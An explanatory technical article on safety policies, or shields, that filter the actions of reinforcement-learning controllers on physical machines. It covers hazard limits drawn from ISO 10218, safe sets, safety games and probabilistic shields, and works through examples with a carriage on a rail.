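# Safety policies for reinforcement learning on physical hardware

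## What is a safety policy, and why does a learning controller need one?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise later scores. On a physical machine, some of those trials can break the equipment or injure a bystander. A safety policy is a separate rule that determines which of the controller's actions may reach the motors. It does not help perform the task, and it applies both during and after learning.

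### The control loop

For example, a motorised cart might run along a track that ends at a wall. Sensors measure the cart's position, and a computer uses their readings to work out the cart's state, which here is its position and speed. The controller uses the state to choose an action, which is a force for the motor to apply. The motor is the actuator, the part that converts a command into motion. It moves the cart to its next state, and the cycle repeats, usually many times a second.

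Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this loop as two equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$$

Here $k$ counts the cycles, $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the action and $y_k$ the sensor reading. The function $f$ describes how the machine moves, $h$ describes how the sensors respond, and $v_k$ is measurement noise. The disturbance $w_k$ covers whatever the model leaves out, such as wind, a worn motor or modelling error. A policy is a function $\pi$ that gives an action for each state, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. Much of the theory assumes that the controller has the exact state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, call this "always a simplification", though a workable one on many machines.

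### Why learning produces unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning usually treats the loop as a Markov decision process. In the version that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use, this consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward $r_t$. It seeks the policy with the highest expected return,

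$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training usually proceeds in episodes. For the cart, one episode might run from the start of the track until the cart reaches its target or hits the wall.

The learner does not know the transition probabilities at first and has to discover what actions do by taking them, which is called exploration. Exploitation means taking the action that has looked best so far. Most of the danger comes from exploration. If the cart earns reward for progress along the track, full power towards the wall scores well in every cycle except the last, and the data do not show that it is a mistake until the cart has collided. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that exploitation can also be unsafe, because the action that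 looks best on current knowledge may still be an unsafe one. Schoellig and colleagues, comparing families of learning-based control, list the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic".

Researchers routinely train policies in simulators, and Schoellig and colleagues credit synthetic data and massively parallel computing with much of the recent progress on complicated machines. Simulation prevents many failures on the hardware, but not all. If the simulated brakes are a tenth stronger than the real ones, a policy that has learned to brake at the last possible moment will hit the wall when it runs on the real machine. Continuing to train on the machine to correct such errors means exploring on it again. Simulators also leave out any event that nobody thought to include.

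A safety policy generally depends on a model too, so the same objection applies to it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. The safety policy's task is easier than the simulator's, though, because its model can omit everything irrelevant to safety, such as where the goal is, and its designer can set a disturbance bound, the largest gap between prediction and behaviour that the safety policy allows for. Calculations within the model cannot establish whether that bound is right for the real machine.

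### The safety policy as a function

Write $\tilde u_k = \pi(x_k)$ for the action that the learned controller proposes. The safety policy is a function $\phi$ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns a permitted action:

$$u_k = \phi(x_k, \tilde u_k)$$

The learned controller $\pi$ is the task policy. It and the safety policy can both be called policies because they return actions, but the task policy takes one input and the safety policy takes two. The task policy also changes with every round of learning and aims to increase reward. The safety policy does not use reward, and in the simplest arrangement it stays fixed throughout training. Hsu and colleagues use "safety policy" differently, for the fallback controller that can take over in an emergency, which is more commonly called the backup controller.

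With the safety policy in place the loop looks like this:

```
            proposed action                permitted action
TASK POLICY ───────────────▶ SAFETY POLICY ───────────────▶ ACTUATORS
     ▲                             ▲                            │
     │                             │                            ▼
     └─────────── state ───────────┴────── SENSORS ◀──────── MACHINE
```

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a safety policy should keep the machine within its safety constraints and, as far as those constraints allow, keep the permitted action close to the proposed one. A safe action therefore passes through unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to leave the machine in the safe set, which is the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. An intervention occurs when the safety policy blocks or changes an action. Some designs act earlier,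 giving the task policy a list of safe actions to choose from.

Separating the safety mechanism from the controller suits learning particularly well. A proof that one version of a neural network is safe does not cover the version after the next update, and a training run may involve thousands of updates. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not re-verify the safety mechanism when the controller changes. They also expect the mechanism to be simpler to verify than the controller, because the proof leaves out the performance objectives.

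Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, separating the safety policy from the task policy does not reduce performance. If a safety policy blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, the best task policy used with it performs as well as the best single policy that must both do the task and satisfy the safety condition. They add that nobody can compute such a perfect safety policy for most robots of practical interest. Real safety policies block some safe actions. A policy that blocks few of them is called permissive, and much of the technical work in the field aims to make safety policies more permissive without allowing failures.

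### Penalties and average limits

Reinforcement learning has two other ways of discouraging failure, and both are easier to set up. The first is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a failure occurs, but choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Suppose a shortcut is worth 5 points and carries a 1% chance of collision, and the penalty is 100 points. The expected loss is 1 point, so a learner that maximises return takes the shortcut and crashes about once in a hundred runs. A penalty of 1,000 raises the expected loss to 10 points, so the learner avoids the shortcut. A very large penalty can also teach the cart to stay where it is, since it is never penalised if it doesn't move. Hobbs and colleagues report that weighting safety in the reward is difficult and can have unintended effects on performance.

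*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two demonstrations in which a simulated delivery drone on a grid receives a negative reward for collisions. This penalty worked better in the first, where a second drone tried to collide with the learner's. Over five runs, the learner with only the penalty eventually avoided collisions and reached a reward similar to that of a learner with a shield, the paper's term for a safety policy. But it took far longer and had collisions on the way, while the shielded learner had none. In the second demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The learner without a shield settled on the route the reward favored, which was the shortest and narrowest one between buildings and carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

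There is still a respectable theoretical case for penalties. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which permit a violation of size $\varepsilon$ and penalize it in the objective. In convex problems, where any local optimum is the best solution overall, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as a hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be satisfied. However, training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the result applies only to the solution, not to the trials that lead to it.

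The second alternative is constrained reinforcement learning. It keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a budget of its own. In a constrained Markov decision process the learner maximises return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad C = c(x_0, u_0) + c(x_1, u_1) + c(x_2, u_2) + \dots,$$

where $C$ is the total cost, $c$ the charge for a violation in a single cycle and $d$ the allowance. This spares the designer the exchange rate between points and crashes. But the limit applies to an average. Let $c$ be 1 for a collision that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be 0.01. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint, and over 10,000 episodes it will crash about a hundred times. Setting $d$ to zero rules out any failure that has a positive probability, but a learner still has to find a policy that meets the condition, and without outside knowledge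 it finds out by violating it.

None of this is a serious defect where failures do little harm. A simulated crash only wastes some computing time. Hsu and colleagues suggest that occasional failures may also be acceptable in a robot vacuum cleaner if they are rare enough. They contrast this with a self-driving car, where the unlikely events that a statistical assessment misses can be the ones that matter most. An average limit also suits harms that build up gradually, such as wear or energy use. A safety policy adds cost, complexity and more components that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one when a simple controller would do the job or when ordinary testing gives enough confidence. A designer can also combine the two approaches by putting the learner behind a safety policy and penalizing it for risky proposals.

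### Origins of the idea

The arrangement is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were trying to help factories that were afraid to update their control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose managers refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the code had shut down production. The usual protection, running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote, did not help. If only a minority of the copies were upgraded, the vote would cancel the improvement, but if the majority were upgraded, a bug in the new code would bring down the system.

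Their answer was the Simplex architecture, which keeps a trusted controller running alongside the new one. The two can produce different commands as long as both meet the same requirements. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later stated the rule that the system should reject any command that might lead to instability and give the rest the benefit of the doubt. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller is meant to stay within the range of conditions that a second controller, using control laws from the older 747, can handle. Reinforcement learning on hardware poses very nearly the same problem, with a learned policy in place of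 the new software.

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human error. It has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since late 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

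Lockheed Martin helped develop Auto GCAS, and its undated page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026.

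Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions only third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. So the designers asked test pilots to fly at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery counts as free of nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system's record is impressive, but it comes from trained pilots, who seldom fly at the ground. A learner that is exploring may propose something dangerous every few seconds, so the same kind of mechanism would have to intervene much more often.

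Shields brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Bloem and others proposed them in 2015 for conventional software that reacts to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues placed one in the learning loop in work that appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018. Their method computes the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings, so the shield applies from the first episode, however slowly the learner improves. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently published a related method the same year. Early applications were mostly computer games, and robots and vehicles came later. The tools have since become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that fits the whole procedure into an ordinary Python training script, though its demonstrations take place in small grid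 worlds.

### One structure, many names

Several research communities arrived at the idea separately, so they use different names for it. Hobbs and colleagues list "sandboxing", "active safety" and "emergency braking" among them, and Hsu and colleagues complain that differences in terminology have led people to reinvent existing methods. The main terms correspond as follows.

| Work | Safety policy | Task policy | Backup controller |
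|---|---|---|---|
| Sha | Simplex architecture | complex controller | simple, high-assurance subsystem |
| Hobbs and colleagues | run-time assurance mechanism | primary controller | backup controller |
| Hsu and colleagues | safety filter | task policy | fallback policy |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | shield | learning agent | no separate name |

Hsu and colleagues find that safety methods with different names all monitor the proposed action and intervene when it is unsafe. They argue that every such system relies on a fallback, even when its designers never specified one as a separate component. Industry also separates proposing an action from making it safe. In the European Patent Office application *Device and Method for Determining Safe Actions* (2023), a policy module samples a "potentially unsafe action" and a safety module derives a safe one from it.

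In the older literature, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which hand control back as soon as the danger has passed, from reversionary controllers, which take over for the rest of the job. A reversionary controller would keep the cart off the wall, but the task policy would lose control for the rest of the job after its first dangerous proposal, so training on hardware generally needs a recovery controller.

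## How are unsafe states and actions defined?

The designer of a safety policy has to express each possible harm as a limit on a measurable quantity and work out which actions lead past that limit, because a computer cannot act on an instruction such as "do not hurt anyone".

### From hazards to a failure set

Defining unsafe states and actions usually starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a machine could do harm. For industrial robots, the main reference is the international standard ISO 10218. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the whole installation, including tools and workpieces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), the final draft of the second part, lists significant hazards but warns that no such list can cover every application. For example, an arm carrying a small hot bolt may be more dangerous than one carrying a large box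 of tissues. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition names 22 tasks to consider in the analysis, up from 10, from commissioning to disposal. The analysis needs more pessimistic assumptions than usual for a learned task policy, because during exploration the policy may propose any force the motor can produce, at any moment.

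Each harm is then expressed as a limit on a quantity that the machine can measure or estimate. The margin is how far that quantity can still move before it reaches the limit.

| Harm | Quantity | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The machine hits an end stop | distance to the stop, $d$ | $d$ |
| A gearbox breaks | joint torque, $\tau$ | $\tau_{\max} - \lvert\tau\rvert$ |
| A motor overheats | winding temperature, $T$ | $T_{\max} - T$ |
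| An arm injures someone | contact force, $F$ | $F_{\max} - F$ |

Taking the smallest of these gives a single margin function, $g(s) = \min(g_1(s), \dots, g_n(s))$, for each state $s$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the failure set as the states where the margin function is negative:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, s : g(s) < 0 \,\}$$

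A state is a failure if it breaches even one limit. Designers often rescale the margins to these limits so that newtons and degrees are comparable, which does not change the margins' signs. The state must also include every quantity that appears in a margin. Position and speed do not show whether a motor is overheating, so a designer concerned about that must add the winding temperature to the state.

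### Limits for robots that work near people

Torque and temperature limits usually come from a manufacturer's data sheet. Limits that protect people are harder to set, and most designers take them from ISO 10218, whose current edition was published in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed this edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard applies only to workplaces, and ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public. The builder of a household robot must therefore justify its limits some other way.

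The simplest limits are on speed. Every installation must have a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s. The standard also defines a class of weak robots, Class I, whose moving mass is at most 10 kg, force at most 50 N and speed at most 250 mm/s. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a robot that exceeds these values falls into Class II and needs more reliable safety controls.

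Where no fence separates people from the robot, limits on contact apply as well. These limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part against something or bumps into one that can move away. The force and pressure figures below come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 contains the same figures. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) state that the 2025 standard adopted the specification's contact limits unchanged. The last column shows the average speed limits they calculated for free impacts by one small arm, the Franka Emika Panda.

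| Body region | Force, clamped | Force, free impact | Peak pressure, clamped | Speed of the Panda arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 0.22 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 1.55 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 2.21 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 1.69 m/s |
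| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 1.54 m/s |

The pressure limits come from an experiment that recorded the pressure at which each of 100 people began to feel pain. DGUV uses the third quartile of the results, which about three quarters of the measured thresholds did not exceed, so contact at the limit may well hurt. The force limits are based on a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. DGUV also gives limits for the head, but it tells designers to lay out the workplace to prevent head contact and to measure contact against those limits only where they cannot fully prevent it. The standard gives the limits in an annex that is guidance, although its main text requires someone to measure the contact forces.

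A safety policy cannot wait for a force reading, because by then the robot has already hit someone. It needs an equivalent limit on speed. Zanella and colleagues derive one by treating the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them to represent the tissue. When the spring is at its shortest, both masses are moving at the same speed, and the spring has absorbed an energy of $\tfrac12 \mu v^2$, where $v$ is the impact speed. A spring under force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Equating the two gives

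$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

For a forearm, the standard values are $m_H = 2$ kg and $k = 40{,}000$ N/m, and the formula for the robot's mass gives about 5.5 kg for the Panda. A force limit of 320 N then allows speeds up to 1.32 m/s. (The table gives a higher speed because it uses the mass that the arm presents in each posture and direction, which is usually lower.) If the forearm is against a wall, it cannot recoil, so $\mu$ rises to the full 5.5 kg. The force limit also falls to 160 N, and the maximum permitted speed drops to 0.34 m/s.

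Zanella and colleagues point out that these limits may underestimate the risk of clamping, because the standard lowers the permitted force but still calculates as though the body part could recoil. They calculate that even the light Panda should not exceed about 0.10 m/s if it might clamp a person's face. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) object to treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed, and they cite laboratory tests in which sharp or edged tools damaged skin at loads within the ISO limits. A safety policy that enforces only the 0.25 m/s limit can therefore allow contact well beyond the force limit.

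Thumm and colleagues require that the arm either does not touch the person or has a kinetic energy $E$ below a threshold for that body part. An "or" of this kind takes the larger of two margins instead of the smaller:

$$g(s) = \max(\text{distance to the person},\; E_{\max} - E)$$

Here the distance counts as negative when the arm and the person overlap, so $g$ is negative only when the arm makes contact with too much energy.

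### Rules that extend over time

Some requirements concern a sequence of states. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of marine traffic rules, which say more than "avoid collisions". Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. Suppose that an arm must slow to 0.25 m/s within half a second of a person entering its work cell. Write $p$ for "a person is in the cell" and $v$ for the arm's speed. A first attempt might be

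$$\mathbf{G}\big(p \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\,(v \le 0.25)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}$ means "at some moment in the next half second". This has a loophole. The arm can slow down for an instant, race for 0.4 seconds and slow down again, and it will satisfy the formula the whole time. A better version is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{H}_{[0,\,0.5]}\,p \rightarrow v \le 0.25\big),$$

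where $\mathbf{H}_{[0,\,0.5]}$ means "throughout the past half second". Once someone has been in the cell for that long, the arm must be slow and must remain slow until they leave.

Adding a clock to the state turns this rule into an ordinary failure set. If $c$ is the number of seconds since the person entered, the margin is $\max(0.5 - c,\; 0.25 - v)$. The method does not work for a rule like "the arm must eventually return to its rest position", which sets no deadline, so there is never a moment at which the arm has definitely broken it.

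Krasowski writes that formalising safety is often tedious, even when the only aim is to avoid collisions. If the definition is too crude, a computer may be able to confirm only trivial actions as safe, such as keeping a car stationary at an urban intersection.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

Blocking only the actions whose next state lies in the failure set is not enough to prevent failure, as the cart from the earlier example shows. Here the cart is a carriage on a rail, and a fixed end stop replaces the wall. The carriage is 1.10 m from the stop and moves towards it at 1.8 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and it holds each action for 0.1 s. The margin $g(s)$ is the distance $d$ to the stop.

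The task policy proposes full acceleration. In one step the carriage covers

$$1.8 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.19 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 2.0 m/s. It has not hit anything, and 0.91 m of rail remains. But to stop from speed $v$ with braking $b$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$, which is $2.0^2/4 = 1.00$ m. Even with full braking from that moment, the carriage hits the stop 0.7 s later at 0.6 m/s. The action was unsafe, although the failure it caused is seven cycles away.

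The outcome could be much worse with a check on the next state alone. If the task policy keeps proposing full acceleration, its first four proposals pass the check. The fifth fails, when the carriage is 0.22 m from the stop, travelling at 2.6 m/s, and needs 1.69 m to brake to a halt. By then every available action fails the check, and full braking only reduces the impact speed to 2.4 m/s.

### The safe set and the safe actions

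The safety policy must therefore keep the machine in the safe set, where failure is still avoidable. The technical name for such a set is a controlled-invariant set, because each state in it has at least one action that keeps the machine inside. Oh and colleagues write $\Omega^*$ for the largest such set that contains no failure. While the carriage is moving towards the stop, it is in the safe set if it has room to brake:

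$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

When it is stationary or moving away, any $d \ge 0$ is enough. At the start it needs 0.81 m and has 1.10 m, so it is in the safe set. At 0.91 m and 2.0 m/s it is outside the safe set, although it has not yet failed.

In symbols, the safe actions in a state $s$ are

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^* \,\}$$

For the carriage, an acceleration $a$ leads to a speed of $1.8 + 0.1a$ and leaves $0.92 - 0.005a$ metres. It is safe if

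$$\frac{(1.8 + 0.1a)^2}{4} \le 0.92 - 0.005a,$$

which simplifies to $0.0025a^2 + 0.095a - 0.11 \le 0$. The largest solution is about 1.12 m/s². The safe actions thus run from full braking at −2 to an acceleration of 1.12, and a well-designed safety policy would let all of them through. None of them reverses the carriage within the step, so it is closest to the stop at the end, and checking that one moment is enough. A machine that can turn round in mid-step needs a check over the whole interval.

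The words "every possible" make the definition depend on the disturbance bound. If the designer trusts the brakes to deliver only $b = 1.8$ m/s² instead of 2, the largest safe acceleration is about 0.19 m/s². Assuming 10% weaker braking cuts the permitted acceleration by more than four fifths, which is why designers are tempted to choose optimistic bounds.

Under these definitions, a machine that starts in the safe set and takes only safe actions stays safe by induction. Every state in the set has at least one safe action, and taking a safe action keeps the machine in the set. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument as the common basis for the methods they survey. They also distinguish safe actions from provably safe ones, which a particular check can confirm are safe. A sound check never approves an unsafe action, but it may reject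 safe ones. The induction still works if the machine takes only provably safe actions, provided that every state it can reach has at least one.

The argument does not cover a carriage that starts a run outside the safe set or exceeds its disturbance bound. Krasowski and colleagues allow the guarantee to stop at the end of an episode, so the final state needs no safe action to follow it. This is harmless in a simulator that resets itself, but a real carriage keeps rolling when the episode ends, so its guarantee has to last until it is at rest.

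### Never, rarely and on average

The induction supports the strongest kind of claim, that the machine never enters the failure set. Many methods can offer only something weaker.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| Never | $\Pr[\,s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\,] = 1$ |
| With probability at most $p$ | $\Pr[\,s_t \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t\,] \le p$ |
| On average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, where $C$ is the total cost of violations and $d$ is now the allowance |

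A guarantee that something unsafe will never happen holds only under its stated assumptions, which must include a limit on disturbances. If a designer models wind with a normal distribution, gusts of any strength have some probability, and no controller can withstand them all. Krasowski notes that only a probabilistic guarantee is then possible. A strict guarantee can also slow the machine down. In Krasowski's example, a vehicle's route crosses that of a moving obstacle. The vehicle clips the obstacle when safety is only one of the aims being optimised, but with a strict guarantee it waits for the obstacle to pass and reaches its goal later.

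A failure probability means little without the period it covers. The carriage takes 36,000 actions an hour, so if it has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on each action, it will crash about once every 28 hours. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which results in 100 mistakes a day.

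When the cost only records whether an episode contains a failure, as in the earlier crash example, the average cost equals the probability of failure per episode. The two differ when the cost measures how long or how severe a violation is. A motor that overheats for one second in every episode has the same average cost as one that overheats for 100 seconds in one episode out of a hundred, but the second motor is much more likely to burn out.

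### When someone else can force a collision

Some failures are beyond the robot's control. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a person who suddenly runs into a stationary robot. If the failure set includes all contact and people may move in any way, a robot with people nearby has no safe set, so no safety policy can guarantee that it avoids failure.

One remedy is to limit what the safety policy assumes people can do. Thumm and colleagues give the example of a top speed of 1.6 m/s for any part of the body, which someone sprinting would exceed. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a person and needs half a second to stop. It travels another 0.25 m while braking and the person covers up to 0.80 m, so it must start to brake when they are at least 1.05 m apart, plus an allowance for slow or inaccurate sensors.

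The other remedy is to narrow the failure set so that it contains only the collisions for which the robot is responsible. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle for "passive" or "legal" safety. Under passive safety the robot must be at rest before any contact occurs, which gives the margin

$$g(s) = \max(\text{distance to the person},\; -v).$$

This is negative only if the arm touches someone while moving, so a stationary robot is always in the safe set and the induction works again. Legal safety, which researchers have applied to self-driving cars, requires the vehicle to obey the traffic rules, so that any remaining collision is caused by someone else breaking them.

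People can still get hurt when a machine meets either goal, because both goals concern who is at fault. An arm that has stopped may be pinning someone's hand to a table, so DGUV requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. A car stopped in a fast lane is still a hazard. Passive safety suits machines that are harmless at rest. A drone in flight cannot simply stop its motors, so its designer has to find another condition it can always reach and maintain, such as sitting on a clear landing area.

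## How are unsafe actions found in a finite model?

For the carriage, a formula for braking distance gives the safe set, but most machines have no such formula. If the designer can describe the machine and its surroundings with a finite number of states, a computer can find the safe set by working backwards from the failure set. Researchers usually call a safety policy built this way a shield.

### A game against the surroundings

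The model consists of the states, the actions available in each, and the states that may follow each action. An action may have several possible next states because the wind may change or a brake may grip badly. For a guarantee that covers every case, the designer treats the surroundings as an opponent trying to cause a failure. In each cycle, the task policy chooses an action, and the opponent then chooses one of the possible next states. Computer scientists call this a safety game. A state is dangerous if the opponent can eventually force a failure from it, whatever the task policy does. All other states form the safe set.

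*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard procedure for finding the dangerous states:

1. Mark every failure state as dangerous.
2. Add each state in which every action gives the opponent at least one reply that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.

In a coarse version of the carriage, for example, the state consists of the number of free cells between the carriage and the end stop, from 0 to 6, and its speed in cells per cycle, from 0 to 3. That makes 28 states, plus one for a crash. In each cycle the task policy brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits. The carriage then moves forward by its new speed. If it is moving, the opponent may push it one cell further. It crashes if it has to move more cells than are free.

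The state (4, 3) means four free cells and a speed of 3. The first pass marks five states as dangerous: (0, 2), (1, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3). From (1, 2), for instance, braking leaves a speed of 1, and a push then moves the carriage two cells when only one is free. The second pass marks (3, 3) and (4, 3). Braking from (4, 3) leaves a speed of 2, and a push then takes the carriage to (1, 2), which the first pass marked. The third pass marks no new states, so the procedure stops. The table shows which pass marked each dangerous state.

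| Speed | 0 free | 1 free | 2 free | 3 free | 4 free | 5 free | 6 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | pass 1 | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | pass 2 | safe | safe |

The shield allows an action if none of the opponent's replies leads to a dangerous state. At (5, 2) it allows braking and holding speed. It blocks acceleration, which would take the carriage to (2, 3) or (1, 3), where it has not yet collided but can no longer avoid a collision. The push serves as a disturbance bound and makes the shield stricter. Without it, only four of the seven dangerous states would still be dangerous.

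Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model. The same procedure works for rules with a time limit if the state includes a clock, but a half-second clock that ticks ten times a second multiplies the number of states by six.

### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes the opponent is too strong. If the model lets the brakes fail at any moment, the opponent will always make them fail, and the carriage is safe only while it stands still. The designer can instead give each possible next state a probability, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and accept a small chance of failure. That chance is usually calculated over a fixed period, called the horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

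Let $\rho_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 in the failure set. Everywhere else $\rho_0(s) = 0$, and longer horizons follow from shorter ones:

$$\rho_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho_{h-1}(s'), \qquad \rho_h(s) = \min_a \rho_h(s,a)$$

The first equation gives the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is no more than a threshold $p$.

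Suppose the carriage has a 10% chance of being pushed each time it moves. In the game, the shield blocks holding speed at (4, 2), because a push would leave the carriage at (1, 2). The carriage would then crash only if a second push came while it was braking, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A shield with a 5% risk threshold would permit the action. The lowest achievable risk also varies widely among the seven dangerous states. It is 1% at (4, 3), 10% at (1, 2), 19% at (3, 3) and 100% at the other four.

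*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested three thresholds on a simulated delivery drone in wind, with a horizon of 20 steps. At 0%, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. At 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, staying slightly further from the walls than a drone with no shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward at these two thresholds than at 0% or with no shield.

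Tempest, a program for computing such shields, calculates the risk of every action once, before training. The designer has to write the model in a specialised notation and supply a function that converts sensor readings into model states. If no action meets the threshold, Tempest's Python library allows only the least risky ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested it on a grid where the learner had a 10% chance of slipping towards lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the learner had few failures. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

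### How small risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose a risky action fails 6% of the time, a safe alternative never fails, and the budget is 10% over four steps. At the first step, the shield calculates the risk of taking the risky action once and acting safely afterwards. The answer is 6%, so it allows the action. At the second step the calculation starts afresh and again gives 6%. A task policy that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability

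$$1 - 0.94^4 \approx 0.22,$$

which is more than twice the budget.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem and considers two alternatives. A shield could count risks already taken, which here would allow the risky action only once, since taking it twice gives a total risk of 11.6%. But such shields are hard to compute, and they restrict the task policy because of past risks that led to no harm. A shield could also block the risky action altogether, but in other models that leaves no action available. The overview therefore keeps the fresh calculation.

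Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of the usual kind can bring every task policy within the failure budget without ever interfering with a policy that is already within it. Their counterexample is a machine that goes left or right with equal probability and has a failure budget of 50%. On each side, one action is safe and the other always fails. A policy that takes the failing action on only one side fails half the time, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. When a policy proposes the failing action on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that takes the failing action only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the failing action on the right, which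 interferes with the policy that takes it only there.

Heck and colleagues show that a similar conflict exists for every budget strictly between 0 and 100%. At 0% there is no conflict, and the shield from the safety game is both safe and as permissive as possible.

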